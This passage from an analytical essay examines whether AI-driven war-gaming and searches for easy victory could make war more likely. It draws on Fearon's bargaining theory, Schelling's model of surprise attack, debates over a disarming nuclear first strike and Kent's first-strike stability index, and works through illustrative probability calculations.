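Pruet and colleagues also argue that deeper planning could itself produce a sudden advantage. They define a planner's horizon as the number of decisions ahead over which it can reliably evaluate consequences, given realistic noise and limits on time and computing power. Many operations, they say, contain traps, moves that look attractive but turn out badly a certain number of decisions later. Their example is the reorganisation of supplies. A side that can see that far ahead can set traps that an opponent with a shorter horizon can't avoid.

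Suppose a defender abandons a town. Taking it looks good to the attacker for the next four decisions, as its troops advance and settle into better positions. At the fifth, the one road behind them can't carry enough fuel, and the defender cuts it. An attacker that plans three or four decisions ahead will walk in, but one that plans five ahead will stay out. Extra computing power may therefore bring no benefit for a long time and then suddenly bring a large one. This is why Pruet and colleagues expect a side's options to increase sharply as its planning depth passes the depth of typical traps.

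A trap can be worth setting even if the opponent will probably ignore it. If a side gains 50 when the trap works and loses 5 when the opponent ignores it, setting the trap has a positive expected gain whenever the chance of success is above 5/55, or about 9 per cent. Pruet and colleagues expect such lopsided gambles to require fewer resources with AI, so that states take more of them even without intending to escalate.

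The argument assumes that a planner can calculate the consequences of war many decisions ahead. Pruet and colleagues support this with general research on how many steps of reasoning people use in games and on making language models explore several lines of thought, but they offer no military data. A chess program that searches one move deeper finds real consequences because it knows the rules, whereas a wargame search finds only what the combat model predicts, and errors accumulate. If each step of a forecast has a 90 per cent chance of being right, a five-step forecast is right 59 per cent of the time and a ten-step forecast 35 per cent. Preparing for several outcomes at each step helps, but at some depth the forecast is still mostly guesswork. If both sides can reach that depth, having ten times the computing power may not help one side forecast any further than the other.

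The argument also depends on a side falling into any trap it can't foresee. Commanders often avoid such traps through simple habits, such as keeping a reserve and not outrunning their supplies. Deep search doesn't always protect a planner either. For example, the Go program KataGo lost games to the ring attack. The advantage in search depth also has to last until the war, and the opponent may be able to buy or copy similar AI before then.

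### Unpredictable opponents and prepared defences

Weisiger doubts that even a perfect planner could count on easy victories. Competent opponents quickly learn to be unpredictable by using mixed strategies, like the defender in the north-south game, so a perfect intelligence would still be defeated a significant share of the time and suffer some losses when it won. Early military AI would probably also have blind spots, which a motivated enemy would look for.

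Being unpredictable gets a defender the best result its position allows, but the position may be poor. With the northern radars down for repair, the attacker in the earlier example could succeed 85 per cent of the time whatever the defender did. Weisiger's argument applies best to peers that each have several good options. It is less reassuring for a much weaker state, or for any state whose defences are temporarily weakened.

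The main historical example in Weisiger's essay is Germany's conquest of France in 1940. The German plan relied on deceiving the French and British about where the main attack would come. If Allied generals had realized sooner that it was coming through the Ardennes, and had sent forces there instead of into the Low Countries, they could have cut off and encircled the German army. Weisiger writes that an AI might have identified this plan as Germany's best option, but that it would still have been a gamble.

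France fell in about six weeks, so a quick victory over a comparable opponent was possible in 1940 for an attacker willing to take the risk. Better prediction might have shown the Germans how large that risk was, or reduced it. Pruet and colleagues suggest that, in the extreme case, AI could approximate what leaders said in private by drawing inferences about human behaviour, without any spying or leak. An attacker who could forecast the French reaction this well would have taken less of a risk. This assumes that the defender's behaviour follows a pattern. If the defender chooses at random, the attacker has to rely on seeing the forces move.

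Weisiger expects even the best plan for attacking a prepared defence to bring heavy losses. Modern firepower destroys forces that gather in one place. Defenders disperse under cover, combine different kinds of weapons and give up ground to gain time, so attackers rarely break through. An AI that could simulate this fighting accurately might find the route through the defences with the fewest losses, but that route would still be "far from free". Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive fits this description.

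A search over starting conditions would look for days when the defence is unprepared. Weisiger's argument barely covers those days. Germany benefited from a version of this in 1940, because the Allies had prepared for an attack somewhere else. AI could make such days rarer by helping defenders notice their own gaps. Weisiger also expects well-supplied defensive positions using advanced AI to become even harder to take.

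### Why destroying 99 per cent is not enough

Nuclear weapons raise the standard much higher. A state might still win a limited war against a nuclear-armed opponent over something minor. To win cheaply on a matter that the opponent considers vital, it would need a disarming strike, a counterforce attack that leaves the opponent unable to retaliate. (Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, worked on such a plan in 1961.)

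If a defender has 100 launchers and an attack destroys each one independently with probability p, the chance that none survives is p¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% |

A disarming strike that destroys 95 of an enemy's 100 nuclear launchers leaves five to retaliate, even though destroying that share of the enemy's best weapons would be a crushing success in most battles. If the attacker had an independent 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, leaders would still be accepting about one chance in ten of nuclear retaliation. Larger arsenals are much harder to eliminate. With a 99 per cent chance per launcher, the attacker's chance of destroying them all is about 90 per cent against 10 launchers, 37 per cent against 100 and 13 per cent against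 200.

Missile defence helps an attacker because it only has to stop the missiles that survive the first strike, so even defences that look purely protective can alarm a rival. If a first strike has a 0.95 chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and each launcher carries one single-warhead missile, the attacker has a 0.6 per cent chance of escaping retaliation. Defences that stopped nine in ten of the surviving missiles would raise that chance to about 61 per cent.

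These figures assume that attacks on different launchers fail independently, but many failures would share a cause. If the attacker's software mistakes one decoy for a launcher, it will probably make the same mistake with every decoy of that type. A warning that gets through can save many launchers at once. Suppose the figure of 0.999 is correct when the attacker's intelligence is sound, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the intelligence is unsound and some launchers are sure to survive. The chance of destroying every launcher then falls from 90 per cent to 81, and even perfect weapons couldn't raise it above 90.

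Shared causes can also make complete success more likely than the table suggests. If an attack has a 0.95 chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, it might miss five in a hundred at random, or the whole method might work 19 times out of 20 and otherwise fail completely. Both leave five survivors on average, but the second has a 95 per cent chance of leaving none and a 5 per cent chance of leaving all 100. An attacker can't tell which case applies by testing weapons one at a time, and it can't rehearse the whole attack against a real opponent.

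### The 2006 model of an American first strike

Lieber and Press (2006) argued in *The End of MAD?* that the United States was close to being able to disarm Russia or China, a condition they called nuclear primacy. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Lieber and Press used a simple computer model of a nuclear exchange and found that a surprise American attack could destroy Russia's long-range arsenal.

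Lieber and Press had chosen Russia as the hardest case, as they explained a decade later in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016). During the Cold War, the same models had shown that a disarming strike would fail. The answer changed because weapons had become far more accurate, sensors had improved and arsenals had shrunk. But the 2006 result depended on Russia being at peacetime readiness, and Lieber and Press thought an attack on an alerted arsenal would probably fail.

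In a letter published in Lantis and colleagues, James Wirtz argued that the model's result followed from its assumptions, which were that Russia would be at low readiness and get no useful warning while American forces prepared for war unnoticed. With the same advantages, he wrote, Russia would have primacy in the model instead.

Wirtz also saw a problem with timing. In calm periods, when a surprise strike might work, leaders have no political reason to attempt one. In a crisis they might have a reason, but both sides would then alert their forces and the opportunity would disappear. Even modest steps, such as sending a few more submarines to sea, would change the odds. In terms of V(c), most of the starting conditions that favour the strike are ones in which nobody would want to launch it.

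In another of the letters, Tom Sauer argued that the exact number of surviving weapons is nearly irrelevant, because one accurate and invulnerable weapon is enough to deter. Wirtz added that even a perfect strike would use up most of the American arsenal and leave the United States temporarily weaker than some smaller nuclear powers. Lieber and Press replied that none of their three critics had questioned the finding that the United States could carry out a disarming strike. Their reply overstated the critics' acceptance of the model, since Wirtz had disputed the assumptions that produced the finding.

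Podvig (2006), in *Open to question*, also argued that Lieber and Press relied on questionable assumptions about the state of Russia's forces. They had cited declines since Soviet times of 39 per cent in long-range bombers, 58 per cent in intercontinental missiles and 80 per cent in missile submarines. Those figures measure how much the arsenal shrank, not how much of the remainder an attacker could destroy. In *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike*, Rethink Priorities later estimated that at least about 450 Russian warheads would survive an American attack, and between 990 and 1,500 American warheads would survive a Russian one. The main reason it gave was that nobody had found a reliable way to locate mobile weapons.

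The 2006 article caused alarm in Russia even among people who thought it was wrong. Safranchuk (2006), in *Beyond MAD*, reports that Russian commentators quickly dismissed its argument and then speculated about why anyone had published it. Lieber and Press noted that Vladimir Putin had vowed to raise defence spending in response to American nuclear advantages. In 2017 the Carnegie Endowment judged Russian fears real enough to be a primary driver of the country's fifteen-year nuclear modernisation, which put more warheads on mobile missiles that are harder to destroy. The article can't have caused the modernisation, which began earlier. But if the computed victory was ever possible, Russia was already changing the conditions that made it possible. Lieber and Press conceded in 2016 that, with enough time and motivation, many countries could make their forces much more likely to survive.

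### AI and the search for hidden weapons

By 2020, analysts were warning that AI could bring such a victory back within reach. That year, as Lin recounts, Paul Bracken argued that AI could combine data from many kinds of sensors into a far clearer military picture. A year later, James Johnson warned that AI could help attackers find mobile missiles and nuclear-armed submarines. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) asked whether AGI would break the deterrence that had kept the superpowers from war. To defeat a second-strike force, an attacker must find its weapons, destroy them and stop any that survive. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that the main obstacle for attackers has been cost rather than physics. A state might manage all three tasks with enough satellites, underwater drones and interceptors, but so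 far that has been too expensive. Pimpale estimates that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, and a rival without comparable AI couldn't keep up.

The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the price of a weapon relative to the price of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles wins the spending race. Pimpale imagines the interceptor's price falling a hundredfold, to $100,000, while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, which would reverse the ratio. But Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold fall, which would make the two prices equal.

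Even a tenfold fall in cost would require large savings in production, which includes materials, welding and assembly. Pimpale's figures come from two American space-launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration and sales another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI made all of that work free, total costs would still be between a third and a half of what they are now. Pimpale expects production to become cheaper too, because parts often cost far more than their materials. A sensor that satellites use to work out their orientation can sell for over $100,000, although its components may cost a few thousand. A rich state might also accept a poor cost ratio and outspend its rival.

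On the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment gave reasons to doubt that AI would make a disarming nuclear strike possible. Water blocks most of the signals that sensors use, the oceans are enormous and getting noisier, and modern submarines are extremely quiet. AI could combine faint signals from many sensors, but an attacker would need to locate every submarine and every mobile launcher at the same moment, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. The defender will also jam sensors, deploy decoys and guard its own waters. Winter-Levy cites research by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for at least 20 years.

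Temporary openings are still possible. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. But submarines were only one part of the Soviet arsenal, and Lieber and Press agree that a disarming strike had become impossible by the mid-1960s.

Lalwani raises a different obstacle by asking whether a president would believe an AI that gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. If not, deterrence could survive even if the AI were right. It would then depend on leaders' doubts about the AI, which might fade as the AI proved reliable in other work.

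Edward Geist's book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, which Lin reviews, argues that more data won't reveal hidden forces, partly because some of the data will be false. To decide which reports to ignore, an analyst needs a theory of who is lying and which sensors are faulty. The analyst can't get that theory from the data, because any data about reliability may be unreliable too.

Geist's other reason comes from the mathematics of computing. If 100 reports might each be true or false, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to consider, or roughly 10³⁰, and ten more reports multiply that by about a thousand. In the worst case, finding the situation that best fits all the reports could take far longer than any war. Lin adds that the worst case may seldom arise in practice, and that a program can often find a good approximate answer much faster than an exact one. An approximate answer may be enough for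 most military purposes, but probably not for a disarming strike, since a picture that is 99 per cent right can still omit a launcher.

Geist also expects the defender to gain more from AI than the attacker does. The defender knows its own forces and can simulate attacks on them to see which countermeasures work, while the attacker has to plan without knowing those countermeasures. *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025), another review, describes the book's idea of "fog-of-war machines", systems of deception that combine AI-generated fakes with false signals and misleading radar returns. These systems would exploit the shared errors that make calculations about a disarming strike so unreliable, because a false signal that fools the attacker's software in one place may fool it everywhere. Lin gives earlier examples of countermeasures. When radar exposed bombers, for instance, their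 operators responded with jamming, clouds of reflective strips and low-level flight.

Those responses took time, and Geist's argument assumes that the defender will have time to respond. Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030 AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast, so that by 2040 the field has made a century's progress at the old rate. Before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines first deployed, the science would be fifty years beyond the level planners had expected it to reach by the end of that submarine's life. This is a thought experiment, not a forecast, and the physics of seawater may set limits that no research can remove. But Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI progress too fast for rivals to answer could change their conclusion.

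A defender may also be slow to respond because it doesn't know it needs to. An attacker that has learned to tell the decoys from real targets has good reason to keep this secret.

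## How could a predicted easy victory make war more likely?

An attacker with a secret advantage still has to decide whether to use it. Count everything in dispute between two states as worth 1, and suppose that state A already holds half of it, so peace is worth 0.50 to A. The winner of a war would take everything, and fighting would cost A 0.15. If A's leaders put their chance of winning at p, they expect p − 0.15 from an attack. Attacking looks better than peace when

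p − 0.15 > 0.50, or p > 0.65.

A leader who believes the chance of winning is 0.90 expects 0.75 from war and attacks. If the true chance is 0.55, war is worth 0.40 on average, which is 0.10 less than A would have had from peace.

A search can easily produce an error of this size. In the example of 10,000 plans of varying quality, the best-looking plan appeared to have about a 0.93 chance of success, far above the threshold, but its true chance averaged about 0.59, which is below the threshold.

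A prediction of low losses also lowers the threshold for war. If A's leaders expect losses of 0.05 instead of 0.15, they need only a 0.55 chance of winning to prefer war. A predicted easy victory combines likely success with low losses, so it raises the leaders' estimate of their chance of winning and lowers the chance they need.

### Why a large advantage doesn't have to end in war

This calculation leaves out the other state, B, which would also be harmed by a war and might make concessions to avoid one. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that because fighting harms both sides, two states that agree on the odds can always find a division that both prefer to war. If both put A's chance of winning at 0.50, and the harm from fighting would be 0.15 for each, A will accept any share above 0.35 and B will let A have anything up to 0.65. The shares in between are the bargaining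 range.

Now suppose A's chance rises to 0.90 and both sides know it. A won't accept less than 0.75, and B would give up everything to avoid a war it expects to lose. The two can still settle without fighting, though on much worse terms for B.

Even a huge military advantage doesn't explain a war unless something also prevents the two sides from making a deal. Fearon finds two obstacles convincing. Governments have private information about their own strength and reasons to misrepresent it, and they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. Fearon is less persuaded by a third explanation, that some issues can't be divided, because governments can usually add side payments or link one dispute to another. An easy victory predicted by AI war-gaming can create both of the obstacles Fearon finds convincing.

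### How large a first-strike advantage can peace survive?

Fearon illustrates the problem of trust with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather leave each other alone than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. The prospect of meeting again doesn't help, because a dead gunslinger can't punish a broken promise.

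For states, let p₁ be A's chance of winning if A strikes first, and p₂ its chance if B strikes first. Let x be A's share in a peaceful settlement, and let c_A and c_B be the two sides' costs of war. A has no reason to attack if

x ≥ p₁ − c_A.

B gets 1 − x from peace and 1 − p₂ − c_B from striking first, so B has no reason to attack if

x ≤ p₂ + c_B.

Some share satisfies both conditions only if

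p₁ − p₂ ≤ c_A + c_B.

In other words, the first-strike advantage must not exceed the two sides' combined costs of war. In each of these examples, war costs B 0.15.

| Situation | p₁ | p₂ | A's cost | Least A will accept | Most B will allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest first-strike advantage | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Same odds, but a cheaper war for A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
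| A wins cheaply if it strikes first | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| A wins cheaply whoever strikes first | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

With a modest first-strike advantage, A's share can lie anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55. If A's costs of war fall, only one settlement is possible. If A would also win 90 per cent of the time by striking first, the first-strike advantage is 0.50 and the combined costs are only 0.20, so no settlement will hold. Both sides would still prefer some division of the stakes to a war, but at any division at least one of them would gain by attacking first.

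If one side would win easily no matter who struck first, the other has to concede a great deal, but peace is possible. War becomes more likely when a plan works only for the side that moves first. A search over starting conditions tends to find such plans because it selects moments when the defender is unprepared, and that advantage disappears if the defender prepares and strikes first.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have ever been large enough to rule out every settlement. European leaders in July 1914 apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first, but even they didn't reason that one side would always want to attack. They had lived at peace with the same military technology until then, and striking first had political disadvantages. Fearon thinks such advantages more likely narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept, which makes other causes of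 war more dangerous. In 1914, for instance, a few costly signals of intent were enough to commit both sides.

The point about 1914 is weaker when the victory is predicted by a computer search. Railways and mobilisation plans took years to develop, and every government knew roughly what the others had. A search could change one government's estimate of p₁ overnight, so a long peace before the discovery would be little evidence that peace could survive it.

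A bold plan can also discourage war. Fearon points out that some offensive methods make both total victory and total defeat more likely. A state that cares most about survival may then find war less attractive, even if its average chance of winning stays the same. Leaders therefore need their staff to report how badly a plan could fail as well as its chance of success.

### Reciprocal fear of surprise attack

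A side might attack out of fear of being attacked, as well as for what it could gain. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two sides' fears of each other could build until they caused an attack that neither wanted. For example, a householder who meets an armed burglar might shoot because the burglar might shoot first, and the burglar might shoot first because he expects the householder to reason this way.

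In Schelling's model, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth h, being surprised is worth −h, and simultaneous attacks are worth 0. P is the chance that the other side attacks when it shouldn't, perhaps because of an accident or because it is irrational. Leaving aside one's own accidents, waiting is worth (1 − P) − Ph and attacking is worth (1 − P)h. Waiting is therefore better when

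P < 1 − h.

If a successful surprise attack is worth 0.5, each side can tolerate up to a 50 per cent chance that the other will attack for no good reason. The limit falls to 10 per cent if it is worth 0.9, and above 1 a state would attack even if it had nothing to fear. A war game that predicts an easy victory raises this value, so two governments may no longer tolerate a level of mistrust they have lived with for years, even if neither has become more hostile.

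Between rational players, fear doesn't build gradually. If P is below the limit for both sides, each can see that the other has no reason to strike, and the only risk is the original one that someone attacks by accident or irrationally. If P is above the limit for either side, both attack at once. Fearon notes that the political scientist Robert Powell later argued that reciprocal fear can't feed on itself between rational adversaries.

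A small danger of war grows more when each side is more nervous about being attacked. Suppose, in a simplified example with invented numbers, that each side starts with a 5 per cent chance of attacking and adds half of the other's chance to its own. The chances settle at 10 per cent. If each side instead adds four-fifths of the other's chance, they settle at 25 per cent. The more nervous sides are two and a half times as likely to attack, although the initial danger is the same.

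Leaders who rely on software to calculate their best move might behave more like the calculating players. They would stay calm at levels of danger that would frighten a nervous government, then suddenly change course when an estimate crossed the limit. Outsiders watching for rising tension might see little of it beforehand.

Schelling also shows that a state can gain by making itself worse at surprise attacks. If a state achieves surprise only with probability Q, its limit rises from 1 − h to 1 − Qh. With h at 0.9, halving Q from 1 to 0.5 raises the limit from 10 to 55 per cent. The state has less reason to attack, and because its rival knows this, the rival has less reason to strike first. A state could also gain by paying to improve its rival's warning system. Schelling compares this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the vault. If one can't afford a padlock,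 the other should buy it. But the rival has to see that the state has lost its capacity for surprise, and a government can't easily prove that it has given up a secret plan.

### Measuring first-strike stability

Glenn Kent, a retired US Air Force general, argued that leaders in a crisis may compare how badly off they would be if they struck first with how badly off they would be if they waited and were struck. He thought the usual test of nuclear deterrence, whether attacking would leave a country worse off than peace, made the wrong comparison. Kent, DeValk and Thaler developed this idea in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (1988), and Kent and Thaler turned it into a single number the following year in RAND's *First-Strike Stability*.

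Kent explains the measure in a memoir that RAND published in 2008. Each side's cost in a nuclear war is

cost = own damage + 0.3 × (1 − enemy's damage),

where damage is the share of what a country values, such as its population and industry, that the war destroys. The factor of 0.3 reflects a judgement that leaders care more about limiting their own damage than about inflicting it. If both sides suffer 70 per cent damage, each has a cost of 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79. The stability index is

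(A's cost if it strikes first ÷ A's cost if it strikes second) × (B's cost if it strikes first ÷ B's cost if it strikes second).

An index of 1 means neither side gains by attacking first, while an index near 0 means at least one side could escape almost all harm by doing so.

Suppose that whichever of two sides, A and B, strikes first suffers 60 per cent damage and inflicts 80 per cent (the numbers are invented). If A then finds a way to destroy most of B's weapons, an attack by A would leave A with 10 per cent damage and B with 90 per cent.

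| | A strikes first | A strikes second | B strikes first | B strikes second | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before A's discovery | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| After A's discovery | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 1.17 | 0.08 |

If a side that waits loses nothing unless it is attacked, its ratio is also a threshold. When the chance of being attacked is above that threshold, the side can expect to lose less by striking first than by waiting. Before the discovery, the threshold is 72 per cent for both sides. Afterwards it is 14 per cent for A and 56 per cent for B. B's threshold falls because waiting has become more dangerous, even though its own first strike is no better than before. A's discovery therefore gives both sides more reason to attack.

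Kent separated first-strike stability from crisis stability, which also depends on stress, ambiguous information and misjudged intentions. He didn't believe anyone could quantify those factors. The distinction matters when a computed victory is false. An analyst who knew that A's plan wouldn't work would calculate an index of 0.51, but A's government would get about 0.08 from its own estimates and act on that.

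Some results contradicted common beliefs about arms control. Kent and his co-authors found American and Soviet forces fairly stable in the late 1980s. They said that simply cutting the number of weapons could reduce stability, because the types of weapon and how they were based mattered more. Sending extra missile submarines to sea in a crisis might look like preparation for war, but it could improve stability by making it safer to wait. According to the memoir, even some cheating on arms treaties could help, since an enemy can't target weapons whose location it doesn't know. The team decided not to emphasise that finding.

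Kent and Thaler (1990) concluded in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* that nationwide defences built to compete with the other superpower's missiles would generally erode stability. In one hypothetical case, each side has defences that can stop 3,800 warheads. After a Soviet first strike, the United States has 3,800 warheads left to retaliate with, and Soviet defences stop them all. After an American first strike, the Soviet Union has 7,000 warheads left, and 3,200 get through American defences. In this case the Soviet Union can protect itself from missiles only by attacking first, which would be dangerous for both governments in a crisis.

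### A real advantage that nobody can show

An AI prediction of easy victory can lead to war in four ways. The predicted advantage may be real, the attacker may wrongly believe in it, the rival may fear that it exists, or it may be about to disappear.

A real advantage should, in principle, let a state win concessions without fighting, but only if its rival believes the advantage is real. Announcing a winning plan won't convince the rival, because a state without one could make the same announcement. To prove its advantage, the state would have to reveal the plan, and a plan that depends on surprise stops working once the rival has seen it.

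Suppose A's plan has a 0.90 chance of success while it is secret and 0.55 once B knows about it. If peace is worth 0.50 to A and fighting would lose it 0.15, a secret attack is worth 0.75. After disclosure, an attack is worth only 0.40, which is less than peace, so B can ignore the threat. A therefore can't use the plan to win concessions. It can only attack or leave the plan unused, and attacking looks better.

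Fearon recounts that Japan faced this problem before its war with Russia in 1904. Many Russians had a low opinion of the Japanese military. Japan's leaders were willing to compromise if Russia would too, and proof of Japan's strength might have won them better terms. But the Russians had no reason to believe mere claims about the quality of Japan's forces, and revealing its war plan could have ruined Japan's chances of winning.

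Some plans lose less when the opponent learns of them. In the north-south game with the northern radars down, a leak reduces the attacker's chance of success only from 0.90 to 0.85. An attack is still worth 0.70 after disclosure, so A could show B the plan and demand more than the status quo, provided B couldn't repair the radars first. A plan can support a threat if it still works against the opponent's best reply. One that depends on the opponent's ignorance is useful only in an attack, and a search that doesn't account for the opponent's replies will tend to produce plans of this kind.

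Pruet and colleagues say it is difficult to know when revealing a secret capability is stabilising and when a state should avoid it. The north-south example suggests part of an answer, which is that disclosure makes an attack less likely if the rival can fix the weakness. But that is also when the state holding the secret has most to lose by revealing it.

### Confidence in a plan that would fail

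False confidence leads to the same decision. A leader who believes in a 0.90 chance won't settle for less than 0.75. A rival who correctly puts the chance at 0.55 won't concede more than 0.70. The true odds leave plenty of room for a deal, from 0.40 to 0.70, but the confident leader would turn down every offer in that range. (When both sides are too optimistic, the gap is wider still.)

Secrecy makes this mistake harder to catch. If the plan depends on surprise, the government will show it to as few people as possible, and an officer who knows that a bridge in the plan can't carry tanks may never see it. Each government may also be hiding the fact that would persuade the other not to fight. The rival can't correct the error by revealing its hidden reserves, for the same reason that Japan couldn't reveal its plan.

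### Suspecting that the rival has a plan

Pruet and colleagues warn that when states know little about what others are doing, they can develop fears that make a pre-emptive strike more likely. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union ran a computer model, VRYAN, partly to warn when the United States might be tempted to strike.

Governments can't count a rival's war plans from space as they can its missile silos. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes how British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters in the days and weeks after the first Soviet atomic test. Even then, some senior American officials didn't want to believe the evidence. According to the essay, there is unlikely to be an equivalent way to detect superintelligent AI. A search for a war plan would be at least as hard to detect, since the computers involved might look the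 same as those running a weather forecast.

In Schelling's model, B's suspicion raises its estimate of P. Whether B then strikes depends on what it could gain, so suspicion is most dangerous when B also has a good first strike. If both air forces are parked in the open, B can save its own aircraft by destroying A's. If B suspects that A has found B's submarines, attacking A might not protect them, and B would do better to move them or build more.

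The Modern War Institute essay also suggests that uncertainty about the nuclear balance could reduce the incentive to strike first, while encouraging arms racing and aggressive intelligence-gathering. A state unsure whether its information is real may hesitate to act on it. That caution depends on leaders remaining aware of their uncertainty, and a simulation result showing a 93 per cent chance of success may not encourage that awareness.

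### Attacking before the weakness is fixed

A temporary advantage also gives a state a reason to attack before it ends. Suppose A has a 0.90 chance of winning this month, but the chance will fall to 0.55 once B repairs its radars. Attacking now is worth 0.75 to A. After the repair, B would concede at most 0.70 and could try to hold A to 0.40. B might promise today to give A 0.80 permanently, but A could not make B keep that promise once the radars work. Powell (2006) likewise treats large, rapid shifts in power as a commitment problem that can lead to war.

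Fearon's version covers an indefinite series of periods. Let q₁ be the rival's chance of winning now, q₂ its higher chance from the next period on, c the cost of war to the declining state, and δ how much the declining state values the next period compared with this one. It attacks when

δq₂ − q₁ > c(1 − δ)².

In the radar example, q₁ is 0.10 and q₂ is 0.45. If δ is 0.9 and c is 0.15, the left side is 0.305 and the right side is 0.0015, so A attacks even if B offers everything it has for one period. The losses from war, c, matter little in this model because a state suffers them once, while the winner gets its way in every later period. Real victories are less permanent, so the model probably overstates the benefit of attacking.

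In this model, the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not a later attack. Fearon considers such preventive motives more common than fear of an imminent attack, and quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

AI could make these deadlines more frequent. According to the Modern War Institute essay, decisive leads in finding hidden nuclear forces are likely to be brief and hard to judge at the time. A government that thinks its lead will last a month has little time to check whether the lead is real. It may also see the other side's repairs or new decoys as a reason to hurry, even though those steps would make everyone safer if it waited.

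The weaker state can face a deadline too. Pruet and colleagues compare two ways AI might improve. If the benefits come gradually, the weaker state loses more by attacking its rival's AI programme than by living with it. If a small lead could suddenly bring a decisive advantage, the weaker state has a stronger reason to attack before that happens. It might attack before the leader's search has found any plan.

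### Theories of quick victory

In a Brookings commentary, Michael O'Hanlon uses wars from 1914 to 2022 to argue that aggressors often expect a quick victory. In 1914, German leaders expected to defeat France rapidly and then turn on Russia, but Germany lost after four years and 10 million deaths. After beating France in 1940, Hitler expected the Soviet Union to fall so quickly that German troops invaded without winter coats. O'Hanlon finds similar overconfidence among the North Koreans and then the Americans in Korea, and in the American belief that helicopters and bombing would win in Vietnam. He suggests that the easy seizure of Crimea in 2014 may have misled Vladimir Putin in 2022.

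Most of these are cases of false confidence. O'Hanlon worries that AI could produce another such case by appearing to offer a fast way to destroy an enemy's leadership. He accepts that rapid victories sometimes happen.

The outbreak of war in 1914 also shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of such theories. O'Hanlon attributes the war to German overconfidence, Taylor to fear of a rival's growing strength, and Fearon partly to perceived first-strike advantages that left little room for a settlement. All three may have contributed, in which case a more accurate forecast of the campaign in France might have removed one reason for war without preventing it.

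Pruet and colleagues' warning about adventurism also applies when confidence is justified, because a better understanding of the situation can reveal a real chance of victory or a real gap in an opponent's defences. In the threshold example, correcting a leader's estimate from 0.90 to 0.55 prevents an attack, but the opposite correction causes one. Better forecasts make war less likely on average only if leaders overestimate their chances more often than they underestimate them.

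### Leaders who fight at poor odds

Leaders also go to war for reasons that have little to do with the odds. O'Hanlon concedes that some wars begin without any expectation of quick success, because the cause seems worth the sacrifice or the leader doesn't care about the suffering. Fearon adds that a small country may fight a war it expects to lose to gain a reputation for being hard to conquer, and gives Finland's resistance to the Soviet Union as an example. He also writes that when Japan attacked Russia in 1904, few Japanese leaders apart from junior officers seem to have been highly confident of victory, and the navy had asked for a two-week delay to even the odds at sea.

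These cases show that a prediction of easy victory isn't necessary for war, but they don't rule out an effect, because other motives also change the odds of winning that a leader will accept. With the cost of war still at 0.15, the lowest acceptable odds depend on how bad the leader expects peace to be.

| How the leader sees peace | Value of peace | Chance needed to attack | Decision at 0.55 | Decision at 0.90 |
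|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory | 0.80 | 0.95 | Stay at peace | Stay at peace |
| Tolerable | 0.50 | 0.65 | Stay at peace | Attack |
| Unbearable | 0.30 | 0.45 | Attack | Attack |

The prediction changes the decision only for a leader who is between satisfied and desperate. A satisfied leader won't attack even with a 90 per cent chance of winning, and a desperate one will attack anyway. Leaders also need a lower chance of winning if they can enjoy a war's benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, which Fearon considers very important in practice. If a leader values peace at 0.50 and puts the personal harm from war at only 0.02, a chance of winning just over 0.52 is enough.

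O'Hanlon's argument is therefore most convincing for governments that want something from a rival but have so far judged war too risky or expensive. A prediction of easy victory could remove their reason for staying at peace. Such a prediction matters less to a government that is fighting for survival.

A leader may also choose war for other reasons and then ask the staff for a plan that promises quick success. An AI search with enough adjustable assumptions could supply one. The forecast would then help the leader persuade a hesitant cabinet, though it had played no part in the leader's own decision. To tell whether a forecast influenced that decision, a historian would need to know what the leader intended before seeing it.

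## When could better calculation prevent a war?

An AI search might restrain a rash leader by showing that a planned attack would probably fail, though it can also persuade a leader that victory will be easy. Better calculation might also help two governments avoid the losses of a war. If they could work out beforehand how it would end, they could divide the stakes roughly as the war would have.

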